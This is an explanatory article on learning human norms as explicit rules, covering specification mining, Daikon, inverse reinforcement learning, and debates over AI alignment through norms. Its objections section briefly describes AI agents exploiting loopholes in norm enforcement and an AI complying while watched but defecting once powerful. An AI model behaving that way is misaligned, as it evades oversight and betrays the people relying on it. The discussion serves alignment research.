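# Learning Human Norms as Explicit Rules from Observed Behavior

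## Traces, rules, norms and rewards

Norm learning is artificial intelligence (AI) research on programs that infer the standards people hold one another to from records of what those people do. These standards can be written as explicit rules, which people can then read, check and correct. Software engineers have worked for more than twenty-five years on the closely related task of inferring the unwritten rules of computer programs from records of the programs' runs. AI systems that learn from human behavior more often infer a reward function, a numerical score that the behavior supposedly maximizes. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed that systems learn norms instead. Whether that would work depends largely on how many of the inferred rules are right and whether people can understand them well enough to correct the wrong ones.

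### Traces and specifications

A trace is a time-ordered record of events or states. For a program run, the entries may be function calls or the values of variables. For a person in a kitchen, they may be events such as using a cup or opening the refrigerator. A specification is an explicit statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough to check against a trace. Engineers who write specifications by hand make mistakes, sometimes with serious consequences. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) points to faulty specifications in the Linux kernel that led to exploitable vulnerabilities. In specification mining, a program infers the specification instead, usually from traces.

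The simplest thing to mine is an invariant, a property that always holds at a given point in a program. For example, the invariant might be that an account balance is never negative when the withdrawal function finishes. A mining tool has data from only some of the possible runs, so it cannot establish that a property always holds. Engineers therefore call a property a "likely" invariant if it has held in every run observed so far.

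Rules about the order of events need a temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time. Amir Pnueli proposed the most common one, linear temporal logic, for the verification of programs in 1977. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". The rule "whoever uses a cup washes it afterward" then becomes:

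`G(use_cup -> F wash_cup)`

Whenever someone uses a cup in the trace, a wash must occur at that step or a later one. A program can check this, and a single use without such a wash makes the whole trace a violation. A trace in which nobody uses a cup satisfies the rule trivially. The formula is looser than the English sentence because one wash at the end covers every earlier use, and the washed cup need not be the one that was used. Real traces are finite, and Kouteili and colleagues read "eventually" as "before the trace ends", so if the camera stops while someone is still walking to the sink, the trace counts as a violation.

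A miner searches a set of candidate rules, which it often builds by filling in templates. For example, it can build 90 candidates with two different events from the template `G(a -> F b)` and ten event names, and it checks each one against the traces. A template-based miner can't find a rule whose form no template covers, however much data it receives.

### An office kitchen

In an invented example, a camera records 20 visits to an office kitchen, and in each visit someone makes a cup of coffee with milk. A miner evaluates four candidate rules.

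| Candidate rule | Formula | Visits that fit | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the cup after using it | `G(use_cup -> F wash_cup)` | 18 of 20 | A norm, sometimes broken |
| Pour no milk until the coffee is in | `(not pour_milk) U pour_coffee` | 20 of 20 | A habit |
| Leave a colleague's labeled bottle alone | `G(not take_bottle)` | 20 of 20 | A norm |
| Stay off the refrigerator | `G(not climb_refrigerator)` | 20 of 20 | Nobody wants to climb it |

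All four are regularities, meaning patterns that the behavior shows whether or not anyone requires them. Only the cup rule and the bottle rule are norms, which are standards that a community treats as binding, so that breaking them counts as wrong and may bring a rebuke or a penalty. Frequency does not separate norms from other regularities. People in the office keep to the usual order of coffee and milk more often than they wash their cups, though they care only about the cups. A miner that keeps only patterns without exceptions would drop the cup rule and keep the coffee-and-milk habit.

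Observing more visits would not fix this. People have a reason to skip the washing, which takes effort, but no reason to change the order in which they pour. A longer record would probably show more unwashed cups and the milk poured in the same order as before.

### The same visits as rewards

A reward function gives each state or action a number, and an agent tries to maximize the total over time, often with later rewards counting for less. Reinforcement learning starts from the rewards and looks for behavior that earns a high total. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. They saw uses for it in teaching machines skilled behavior and in finding out what a natural system optimizes. The approach is attractive partly because a short reward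 function can replace a long description of what to do in every situation.

The problem has no unique solution. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many reward functions yield the same observed behavior, and that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, give the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any behavior because every action is then equally good.

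A common remedy, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, drops the assumption of perfect behavior. It makes the probability of a trace proportional to exp(R), where R is the total reward along the trace, and then picks the rewards that make the observed traces most probable. In the kitchen, suppose that two kinds of visit differ only in whether the person washes the cup. Washing is nine times as frequent as not washing (18 visits against 2), so the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. For coffee before milk, the count is 20 against 0. No finite difference in reward fits these counts best, so the estimate grows until something outside the data stops it. The learned rewards therefore rank the behaviors by frequency, with the habit of pouring coffee before milk far above the norm of washing the cup.

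Shah and colleagues try to do better by explaining behavior through both individual preferences, expressed by a reward function, and shared hard constraints, which are states that nobody may enter. Their algorithm considers as constraints only states that no demonstrator visited. It repeatedly adds the one whose prohibition makes the observed routes most probable, and stops when the gain becomes small. If the inferred preferences would lead people through a state and none of them ever goes there, a prohibition is a good explanation. In the kitchen example, this method could in principle distinguish the bottle from the refrigerator if the learner knew that people like juice and do not care for climbing.

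The method worked only partly in their experiment. Simulated travelers that preferred grass or rocks produced 20 routes on a six-by-six grid, and none of them were allowed to enter water. The algorithm marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary cells that no traveler had crossed. This method could not learn the cup rule at all, because two visitors left a dirty cup behind, and a state that occurs in the record can never become a candidate for prohibition.

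### Habits, rules and sanctions

The cup rule is a norm because of something the counts don't record. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in the chapter "Sovereign and Subject" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), asked how a group's habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights differs from its rule that men bare their heads in church. In both cases most of the group behaves the same way, and the behavior need only be general, "not necessarily invariable", so exceptions do not count against a rule.

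A habit requires only that people's behavior converges, and someone who stays home on Saturday need not face criticism. Where there is a rule, people treat deviation as a fault and press for conformity. They regard the deviation as a good reason for criticism, and the person at fault generally agrees. The criticism reflects what Hart called the internal aspect of rules, which is that at least some members of the group see the behavior as a standard for everyone. Chess players, for example, not only move the queen in similar ways but also have views about how anyone ought to move it. Hart did not say how many members must take this attitude, or how often, and he compared the question to how many hairs a man may have and still be bald.

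In the chapter "Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules", Hart imagined an observer who records only what can be seen from outside, including hostile reactions to deviation. The observer can learn to predict those reactions and may live in the group without trouble. He treats a red light as a sign that traffic will probably stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a reason to stop. Hart held that a description in terms of signs and probabilities alone does not describe rules. But he allowed that an outsider can report that the group accepts a rule without accepting it himself, and a norm-learning program would need to do only this.

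Hart's account has critics, of whom Ronald Dworkin is the best known. One objection is that a practice can exist without a rule. For example, people generally stand back from the curb of a busy road, though no rule requires it. A passer-by may shout at someone who stands too close, but the shout is a warning, so an observer who counted every sharp remark as evidence of a norm would wrongly infer one here.

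A more recent paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), defines normative behavior by how people react to it. Behavior is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, and a pattern is conventional when people reproduce it because of precedent. The sanction can be as light as a reminder of the proper way to behave, and it need not reach the offender, because others learn from hearing about it. Leibo and colleagues reserve "norm" for patterns that hold among strangers across a society. The kitchen example uses the word more loosely, with the office as the community.

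Sanctions can depend on distinctions that are not visible in the behavior. Leibo and colleagues describe a study by Mathew and Boyd among the Turkana, a pastoral people in Kenya whose men join in cattle raids. Participants heard stories about a warrior who failed to contribute to the fighting. They endorsed sanctions, such as criticizing him or refusing to lend him an animal, more often when he was a coward than when he was unskilled.

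Suppose the kitchen camera also records speech, and a colleague calls one of the two offenders back to wash the cup. That remark is better evidence for the cup rule than the 18 clean cups, and some learning systems use evidence of this kind. Reactions don't show whether there is a rule about the bottle, because nobody has taken it and so nobody has objected. The same is true of the refrigerator. Perfect compliance is ambiguous for any observer. Hart remarked that some laws prohibit what many people "would never think of doing", and an observer can't tell whether those people are obeying the law or are indifferent to what it prohibits.

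A list of explicit rules may capture only some human norms. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) separates explicit norms, which people can state in standard language, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People who share a culture mostly agree on which cases break an implicit norm, but they cannot state one consistent rule behind their judgments. The theory implies that implicit norms guide most social behavior. This is a theoretical claim, not one based on a count of norms, but if it is even roughly right, a learner that outputs explicit rules will miss or only crudely approximate much of what guides social behavior.

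### Counting the mistakes

A false rule is an inferred rule that is not required. Precision is the share of inferred rules that are real, and recall is the share of real rules that the learner infers. In the kitchen example, a learner that accepts only patterns without exceptions infers three rules. If the two kitchen norms are the office's only real rules, one of those three is real, so precision is one third and recall is one half. Accepting patterns that hold in at least 18 of 20 visits improves both figures, because the learner then infers all four candidates, including both norms. Precision rises to one half and recall to 1.

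The choice of candidate rules matters as much as the threshold. Nobody juggled in the kitchen or lay down on the floor, so the learner would infer rules against both if the templates included them. Ten more such prohibitions would bring the total to 14 inferred rules, two of them real, and reduce precision to one seventh with the same data and method.

A false alarm is a reported violation in which nothing was wrong. Suppose the office uses the original four rules to monitor 100 further visits. In 30 visits someone pours the milk first. In 10 someone leaves a cup unwashed, but in two of those the water is off and no colleague would object. Nobody touches the bottle or climbs the refrigerator. The monitor reports 40 violations, and 32 of them, or 80 percent, are false alarms. Thirty come from the false rule about milk and two from the cup rule, which is real but has an exception that the formula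 lacks. The rule about the refrigerator is also false, but it causes no false alarms because nobody breaks it.

Deleting either the refrigerator rule or the milk rule raises precision from one half to two thirds. Deleting the refrigerator rule leaves the false alarms at 32, however, while deleting the milk rule cuts them to two. The number of false rules depends only on the list of rules, but the number of false alarms also depends on how often people do what a rule forbids, so neither figure can replace the other when comparing methods.

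The milk rule is an example of overfitting, because the learner mistook a coincidence in the observed traces for a general rule. Kouteili and colleagues show the same error in FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding holes. From two successful and two failed traces, their miner correctly inferred that the player must eventually reach the goal, but also that the player must never move up. The second rule separated the successful traces from the failed ones but has nothing to do with the game. A controller built from these rules went straight down and fell into a hole. Once the data included that failure, the miner inferred that the player must avoid two of the three holes, and the next controller fell into the third. After one more round, the rule covered all three holes and the controller won consistently.

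New traces corrected the rule because each fall marked its trace as a failure. Further visits to the kitchen would similarly show that the milk rule is wrong, as soon as people poured the milk first and nobody minded. More visits would not correct the refrigerator rule, because it will fit every visit as long as nobody wants to climb.

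## The proposal to learn norms instead of values

Despite mistakes like the refrigerator rule, advocates of learning norms argue that norms are easier to learn than everything people value, and that an AI system that respects norms might be safe enough. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher (not the Shah of the grid experiment above), argued for this in 2019. Tan Zhi-Xuan gave a more political version of the argument in a 2022 talk. Abram Demski took a related position in *Learning Normativity*, using language as his main example of a standard that people learn without a full statement of its rules.

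### Four premises

The argument for learning norms starts from the premise that avoiding catastrophe mainly requires knowing what not to do. Rohin Shah pointed out that people don't need AI systems to do exactly what they want, as long as no system fails so badly that nobody can build better ones afterward. Ordinary AI research already makes progress on learning what to do, so he saw the danger in systems that don't know what not to do. A cleaner, for example, knows not to break the vases even though the person hiring them never mentions it. Shah thought that following norms might plausibly be enough to prevent catastrophe, with people still in charge of the long-run future, but not that it would give an AI system human values. The premise is convincing for harms that people already recognize as wrong. It is less convincing for harms of omission, because some norms require action, such as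 helping an injured person, and for harms from technologies too new for any norm to cover.

The next premise is that people learn norms reliably. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things, while adults struggle to say what their values are, to the extent they have settled ones. This shows that norms can be learned, and researchers can test a system on norms that everyone knows. But the premise doesn't support writing norms down as rules. Demski noted that native speakers are good at recognizing correct usage without knowing the rules explicitly, and that children are usually fluent before anyone teaches them grammar. The rules people can state usually apply and are somewhat useful for teaching, but they are incomplete.

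The argument also assumes that behavior provides evidence of norms. Shah's examples were a clean carpet and an unbroken vase. The carpet would be dirty if people walked over it in muddy shoes, so a clean carpet is evidence that they take care, even if the observer never sees them do so. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, whose work on incomplete contracts influenced both Shah and Zhi-Xuan, added that many preferences already reflect norms, because people choose partly by predicting how their community will respond. Demski agreed that behavior holds a lot of information about norms but denied that imitation is enough to learn them. A child learning a language has to tell correct usage from slips of the tongue, and teachers, demonstrations and dictionaries can all be wrong.

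The last premise, that people can inspect and contest explicit rules, matters more to Zhi-Xuan than to Shah. Shah suggested extending methods that learn rewards, or research on agents that join an unfamiliar team, and neither approach has to produce a list of rules. Zhi-Xuan started from the fact that there will be many people and many AI systems. A system that perfectly served one person's preferences could be disastrous for others, and a single system that maximized the sum of everyone's preferences would face practical and political obstacles. Zhi-Xuan proposed instead that communities decide which roles AI systems should play and which norms go with each role. An energy grid might have to be equitable as well as efficient, and a personal assistant might have to protect privacy and refuse to help its user abuse others. The proposal is contractualist, meaning it justifies principles by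 what people could reasonably agree to. For this kind of public agreement, people must be able to find out which norms a system has learned. The talk did not test whether people can read and check such rules in practice.

### Why rewards are hard to infer

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given behavior. If the demonstrator is perfectly rational and the learner knows how actions change the world, a reward function fits when

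`Q(s, observed action) >= Q(s, a)`

for every state s and every alternative action a. Here Q is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, from taking an action once and then continuing as the demonstrator does. The solutions include the all-zero reward, and multiplying any other solution by a positive number gives a further one. Ng and Russell chose among the solutions by favoring rewards that make deviations from the observed behavior costly, and by favoring small rewards. These preferences come from the researcher, not the data.

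The size of a reward matters when an agent has to trade one thing off against another. Suppose that in the 20 kitchen visits, taking the colleague's bottle was never worth more than 8 units to anyone. A penalty of 9, 10 or 10,000 would explain why everyone left it alone. We can't tell from the visits which penalty is right, because nobody faced a greater temptation.

Real people are also not perfectly rational. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2020), Rohin Shah agreed that to infer what people are trying to do, an observer has to know how they are trying to do it. As an example of a bias, he said that people discount the future more than could plausibly be rational. If an office worker wants a clean cup but keeps putting off the washing-up, a learner that assumes perfect rationality will conclude that he does not mind a dirty one.

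Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behavior alone cannot determine what a person values. They described a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns rewards into behavior. Any behavior fits a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing exactly that. It fits equally well with the reward's sign reversed and a perfectly irrational planner, which always does the worst thing available. It also fits a reward of zero and a planner that ignores rewards. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because these absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. The learner needs assumptions about how people fall short of rationality, and it cannot get them from the behavior.

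Norm learning does not entirely solve the problem, because a learner still has to decide whether the two unwashed cups in the kitchen were lapses, permitted exceptions or evidence against the rule. Sanctions help with that decision, but a reward learner could use them too. A rule's clear advantage is that it needs no magnitude. If the learner has correctly inferred that people must leave the bottle alone, it does not have to choose between a magnitude of 10 and one of 10,000.

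Rewards also work badly for norms that depend on the past. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, simulated a robot that should give a patient care only if the patient's latest signal was consent. At each step the patient gave consent with probability 0.1 and withdrew it with probability 0.1. An inverse reinforcement learning program received 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each and then acted on the rewards it had inferred. In each of 500 trials, it acted wrongly in 30 to 70 percent of the steps.

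The result depends a good deal on the setup. The state included whether the robot had given care at the previous step, so a robot with no other memory could have complied by obeying each new signal and otherwise repeating its last action. The program could not learn this because it attached rewards only to states. With such rewards, the same action is always best in this simulation, because the next state depends on the robot's action and on chance but not on the current state. Rewards for particular actions in particular states would have been enough for the program to learn the behavior.

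The more general argument is stronger. Designers can expand the state to include whatever a norm requires the agent to remember, but as Kasenberg and colleagues replied, knowing in advance what to include is nearly the same as knowing the norm. If the norm is written as a temporal-logic rule, software can work out from the rule what the agent must remember. People must still supply the basic vocabulary, such as "consent given", which Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledged may be hard to obtain in reality.

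### Constraints and costs

Suppose an act would gain an agent 12 units and would break a norm. If the norm is a cost of 10, the agent comes out ahead by 2 and performs the act. If the norm is a constraint, the agent chooses only among acts that comply, and the 12 units make no difference. With g(a) for the gain from an act and v(a) equal to 1 if the act breaks the norm and 0 otherwise, the two agents solve different problems:

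- Cost: choose the act with the highest `g(a) - 10 * v(a)`.
- Constraint: choose the act with the highest `g(a)` among those with `v(a) = 0`.

A penalty of 100 would stop this act but not one that gains 101, and a more capable agent is likely to find violations that gain more. This makes it dangerous that observed behavior doesn't settle how large a penalty is. If people never faced a temptation above 8, their behavior is consistent with a penalty of 10, and an agent that learned that penalty would take the bottle when doing so gained 12.

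Constraints can leave an agent with no permitted act when rules conflict. Suppose a robot must never enter a home uninvited and must always help people in danger, and it sees someone trapped in a burning apartment. Whatever it does, it breaks one of the rules. An agent that treated violations as penalties could still choose an act.

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Matthias Scheutz and Little, 2025) describes an earlier method from Scheutz's group for handling conflicts between norms. Each norm has a weight, and when norms conflict, the agent breaks those with the lowest total weight, for as short a time as possible. If the norm against entering uninvited has a weight of 1 and the norm to help has a weight of 5, the robot goes in. Because the weights apply only to conflicts between norms, the agent still can't break a norm for a gain of 12.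 But somebody has to set the weights or infer them from behavior, which brings back some of the difficulty of inferring rewards. The group developed methods for inferring the weights, but these were feasible only in small domains.

Exceptions cause trouble even without a conflict. The cup rule has to lapse when the water is off, but if it lapsed whenever washing was inconvenient, it would hardly be a rule. Designers must also decide what probability of a violation to tolerate, because a robot that may not take any chance of scalding a colleague cannot carry coffee through the office. Demski treats stated rules as very likely, but not certain, to apply in typical cases. This allows for exceptions but gives up the firm refusal that made constraints attractive. The philosophical paper *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that AI systems built on duty-based morality might pose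 safety risks beyond those of imperfect training.

### Objections and replies

A system that follows the wording of a norm can defeat its purpose. Zhi-Xuan called this "mere compliance" and wanted AI systems to infer the unspoken terms of a norm as well. Such a system would assign probabilities to several formal interpretations of the same sentence and ask people when it was unsure. One critic objected that all the safety then comes from understanding the spirit of the rules, which takes much the same computation as learning human values. Zhi-Xuan replied that most uses of AI carry role-specific restrictions, which a system can learn without working out everyone's preferences. That seems right for a scheduling assistant but doubtful for a general agent whose role has no clear limits. Interpretation also weakens the case for explicit rules, because the more a system's conduct depends on how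 it interprets a rule, the less people can learn about that conduct by reading the rule.

Even a well-interpreted prohibition leaves loopholes for an agent that still has the goal the rule blocks. An agent forbidden to take a labeled bottle of juice from the refrigerator might leave the bottle there and pour the juice into its own glass. Safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. Rohin Shah thought this problem very likely if the norms were fixed in advance, but perhaps manageable if they changed as fast as the world did, and he said it was too early to know how pessimistic to be. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms for competitive advantage. Updating the norms works only if people survive the first use of each loophole and notice it, and neither is certain for the catastrophes that motivate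 the argument.

Other critics object that human norms are suited to human abilities. Norms about lobbying, for example, may assume a certain balance between the power to persuade and the power to resist persuasion. An AI system could send every legislator a thousand tailored arguments a day without breaking any of these norms. Zhi-Xuan replied that AI systems would at first mostly assist people in existing jobs, where existing norms or extensions of them apply, which would leave time to adjust other norms. Zhi-Xuan conceded that this was "a big 'if'" and that the objection would be serious if automation came suddenly, though learning preferences would then be even harder.

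Learning norms from behavior may also entrench bad customs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that a community's norms can be more or less fair, and that people can criticize and change them. Zhi-Xuan agreed that many existing norms are bad and wanted AI systems to understand what norms are for, point out contradictions and propose revisions, while people made the decisions. The standard would be what people would agree to after fair deliberation, not what they currently do. A critic asked how to reach such agreement, since a majority vote could let 60 percent of the public exploit the other 40, and requiring unanimity would settle nothing. Zhi-Xuan could offer only an ideal that democracies approximate very roughly. Explicit rules do help here, because if a system has learned that some group of people must wait longer for service, that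 rule is written down and critics can strike it out.

The hardest objection to answer is that knowing a norm differs from being motivated to follow it. Hart's outside observer, who can predict hostile reactions without accepting the rules, knows the norms well. An AI system could similarly comply while people are watching and stop once it becomes powerful enough. Shah's appeal to human learners does not help, because people usually learn norms together with some desire to follow them. Zhi-Xuan answered that the talk was about choosing the right target for training, and that getting a system to pursue it was a separate but still important problem.

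Explicit rules allow a partial reply, because a program other than the agent can apply them. Scheutz and Little mention earlier work in which a "normative supervisor" continually checks a learning agent's actions against given norms. Such a supervisor does not rely on the agent's motives, but it misses any harm that the rules don't describe. Demski's follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, suggests that people should also be able to mark patterns of reasoning as good or bad without spelling out their consequences. This would require them to understand the reasoning, and Demski acknowledged in the original proposal that people can't expect to understand every model.

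### Explicit rules or editable rewards

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how explicit the norms should be and where they should come from. One option is to use existing written rules. *Law-Following AI* (2025) argues that the law should impose duties on AI agents about as broad as those it imposes on people, and should require designers to build agents that rigorously satisfy those duties. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of training systems to follow company-written policies or satisfy individual users' preferences. Laws have public authority and reduce some of the guesswork for the learner, but they don't cover most of what happens in an office kitchen. Rohin Shah regarded written norms as only a starting point because reading them literally goes wrong in many unusual cases.

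In *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield (2025) doubts that any fixed document is enough. She argues that AI systems should understand the shared judgments by which a community decides what is acceptable, and adapt as those judgments change. On this view, a list of inferred rules would be out of date as soon as the community's judgments changed. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Levine, Franklin, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, keeps the ideal of agreement but proposes that AI systems approximate it with heuristics that trade effort against accuracy. Both emphasize the ability to make normative judgments more than a finished set of rules.

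Scheutz and Little defend explicit norms because an agent can cite them to justify its actions, even when the norms conflict, whereas an agent trained only on rewards has nothing to cite. Their learner observes shoppers in a simulated supermarket and is deliberately conservative. If every observed shopper takes the same action in a given state, the learner records that action as obligatory. If shoppers differ, it records all of the observed actions as permitted, and it treats everything else as forbidden unless it has contrary evidence. It then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions. It can also infer more general rules from shoppers who take different routes. If they all pick up a basket and later pay, it can infer that a shopper must at some point have a basket and afterward pay. Scheutz and Little report that the agent learned faster than standard methods and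 broke no norms.

That safety comes with many false rules. In the kitchen, such a learner would forbid pouring the milk first and climbing on the refrigerator. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one available. The method also depends on demonstrators who never break a norm. If one visitor washes a cup and another in the same situation walks away from it, the learner concludes that both actions are permitted, so two careless people out of 20 would erase the cup rule.

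People may be able to inspect and correct what a system has learned without explicit rules. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning a reward model from examples of expert behavior, separately from any agent that will use it. Current methods often mix what a system has learned about acceptable behavior with the rest of its parameters, so developers can't reuse it in another system or correct it without retraining. A separate reward model could serve many agents. Automated testers would search for states it scores wrongly, experts would review the most informative cases, and each correction would need to pass further tests and receive human approval before taking effect.

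This would provide some of what Zhi-Xuan wanted from explicit norms, but an auditor has to find a reward model's errors by trying cases, rather than by reading a rule, and may miss a bad region that no test reaches. Malomgré and Simoens also describe a trade-off in editing. Methods that compare each new case with stored examples are easy to correct locally but often generalize poorly when cases have many features. Deep neural networks generalize better, but changing one part can damage what they learned elsewhere. The paper is a proposal, illustrated by a toy world in which the audit finds and repairs one wrongly scored region. The method still relies on rules. Its first step filters the expert data through formal constraints written by people, and its automated testers then check the reward model against constraints that other methods have inferred, some of them from demonstrations.

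## Daikon: properties inferred from program runs

Software engineers began inferring constraints from records of behavior in the late 1990s because programs depend on properties that programmers seldom write down, and someone who changes the code later can break one without noticing. In *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999) proposed recovering such properties by running a program and looking for patterns in the values it computes. Their tool, Daikon, infers likely invariants, which concern the values of variables at one point in a program, while other tools mine rules about the order of events.

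### From runs to likely invariants

One of Daikon's first test programs came from David Gries's textbook *The Science of Programming*. It sums the numbers in an array `b` of length `n` and stores the total in `s`. Gries had written a formal specification for the program, so the researchers could judge Daikon's output against an independent standard.

Daikon works from a trace of a program's variables. To record it, companion software inserts instructions into the program that write the variables' values to a file at chosen points. For the array program, these points were the start, the end and the top of the summing loop. The researchers ran the program on 100 arrays, each with 7 to 13 random numbers between -100 and 100. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) report in a longer article with the same title that this produced 1,307 records.

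To build its candidates, Daikon first adds "derived variables", which are expressions that a programmer might care about, such as the length of the array, `size(b)`, or its total, `sum(b)`. It then fills in templates with every combination of one, two or three variables. In some templates, a variable is constant, stays within a range or is never zero. In others, one variable is smaller than another, or three variables satisfy `z = ax + by + c`. Because `sum(b)` counts as a variable, the template for equality produces `s = sum(b)`, even though no template involves adding up an array.

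The number of candidate properties grows quickly with the number of variables. In a 563-line C program that Ernst and colleagues also studied, Daikon had to consider an average of 71 variables at each recorded point, 65 of them derived. Those 71 variables form 2,485 pairs and 57,155 triples, and several templates apply to each.

Daikon checks each candidate against the records one by one and discards it at the first contradiction. If a template has unknown coefficients, Daikon computes them from the early records and tests them on the later ones. Most false candidates fail within a few records, so the search takes much less time than you would expect from the number of candidates.

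Of the candidates that survive, Daikon leaves out those that could easily be coincidences and those that follow from others. If it reports that `n` lies between 7 and 13, for example, it doesn't also report that `n` is at least zero. The version that Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) describe in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* checks for 75 kinds of invariant, and skipping redundant invariants reduces the number of checks by 99 percent.

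The researchers also ran the array program on a second set of 100 arrays. The average length and average value were the same as in the first set, but the lengths and values varied much more. The table shows what Daikon reported for the end of the program.

| Property | First 100 arrays | Second 100 arrays | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s = sum(b)` | Reported | Reported | The purpose of the program |
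| `n = size(b)` | Reported | Reported | A condition that Gries left out |
| `b` and `n` do not change | Reported | Reported | How the program works |
| `n` is between 7 and 13 | Reported | Only `n >= 0` | The choice of test arrays |
| Every element is at least -100 | Reported | Not reported | The choice of test arrays |

Daikon recovered everything in Gries's specification, plus a condition he had omitted that the program needs in order to be correct. It did equally well on the other formally specified programs in two chapters of the book. The second set of arrays was no larger than the first, so its greater variety removed the two accidental properties.

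Daikon discards a property after a single contradiction, which suits computer programs because their traces are exact. Ernst and colleagues contrast their data with the noisy data that most machine learning methods expect. Records of human behavior contain lapses, so Daikon would discard the cup rule. The 2001 article suggests that a nearly true property deserves attention, because the exceptions may point to a bug or a special case. A norm learner would have to focus mainly on such properties.

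### The coincidence test

Suppose that a variable takes whole-number values from a range of size r that includes zero, but that it was never zero in any of s samples. If all r values are equally likely, the chance that one sample is not zero is 1 - 1/r. For s independent samples, the chance of never seeing zero is

`(1 - 1/r)^s`

Daikon reports that the variable is never zero only if the probability of seeing no zeros by chance is below a limit that the user chooses. With ten equally likely values, that probability is 0.9^s after s samples. It is about 12 percent after 20 samples and first falls below 1 percent after 44. Ernst and colleagues used a 1 percent limit in their papers, partly to show what spurious results look like, and recommended a much lower one for real use. If a tool checks a million false candidates, a 1 percent limit could let through about 10,000. A limit of 0.01 percent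 would require 88 samples in the same example.

The test gives the probability that the observed pattern would arise by chance if every value in the range were equally likely and each sample were drawn independently. As the 2001 article points out, this is not the probability that the property holds in general.

The array program shows what happens when samples are not independent. At the top of the loop, Daikon reported that `n` never equals the last element of the array, a meaningless coincidence. The last element had about 200 possible values, so the formula requires roughly 900 samples to rule out chance. With only 100 arrays, there was about a 60 percent chance that none would contain a match. But the program passed the top of the loop 1,107 times, and Daikon counted the unchanged values again on each pass. Ernst and colleagues later fixed this by counting a value only when the program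 had newly assigned it. Records of human behavior can contain similar repetition. If one employee makes 15 of the 20 recorded visits to the office kitchen, her habit of pouring coffee before milk appears 15 times in the record, though it is closer to one piece of evidence than to 15.

Human behavior violates the assumption of equal likelihood even more. Suppose a miner lists ten things a visitor might do while the coffee brews, including climbing on the refrigerator, and treats them as equally likely. Under that assumption, the chance of seeing no climb in 44 visits is below 1 percent, so after 44 such visits the miner reports a rule. If people actually climb on refrigerators once in 1,000 visits, that chance is about 96 percent, and the miner would need 4,603 visits without a climb to bring it below 1 percent. Even then, the test would show only that people climb less often than once in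 1,000 visits.

A strict statistical test also misses real rules about rare situations. Suppose the fire alarm has gone off three times and everyone left the building each time. Under most assumptions, three samples are too few to rule out coincidence. Programmers can usually create more samples by running more tests, but someone observing an office cannot keep setting off the alarm to collect them.

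### How many of the properties were correct

Nimmer and Ernst (2002), in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, measured Daikon's accuracy with ESC/Java, a static verifier. ESC/Java examines a program's text without running it and tries to prove that certain errors, such as reading past the end of an array, cannot occur. It needs annotations from the programmer. Nimmer and Ernst ran Daikon on 11 Java programs and inserted the inferred properties as annotations. They then made as few changes as possible to get ESC/Java to verify both the annotations and the absence of run-time errors.

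Daikon reported 554 properties, and ESC/Java verified 530 of them, a precision of 0.96. Nimmer and Ernst had to add 55 that Daikon had missed, for a recall of 0.91. For individual programs, both figures ranged from 0.76 to 1. Most of the 24 unverified properties were true, but ESC/Java could not prove them.

These are strong results, but the conditions were favorable. The programs were small, with at most 1,031 lines excluding comments and blank lines. Nimmer and Ernst improved inadequate test suites, often guided by the properties that ESC/Java had failed to verify. They left out properties that ESC/Java's annotation language could not express. They also removed redundant properties by hand, but this lowered the precision figure because almost all of those properties were verifiable. The recall of 0.91 covers only the properties that ESC/Java needed for its proof, not everything worth knowing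 about these programs.

Daikon missed some properties because its templates could not express them. For example, one program stores a queue in an array and clears the unused slots. Which slots are unused depends on whether the queue has wrapped around the end of the array, and this condition was too complicated for any template. Daikon's precision on this program was 1, but its recall was the lowest of the 11 programs.

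*A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts* (Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer, 2009) compared the contracts Daikon inferred with those programmers wrote. Contracts are checkable statements of what code requires and guarantees, and programmers routinely write them in the language Eiffel. The study used 25 Eiffel classes, or program modules, from sources including standard libraries and students' work. Daikon inferred more than 19,500 contract clauses. It produced about five times as many relevant clauses as the programmers had written, but found only about 60 percent of the programmers' own. Meyer (2009) hinted at this outcome in *Contracts written by people, contracts written by machines*, remarking that machines and people are good at different things.

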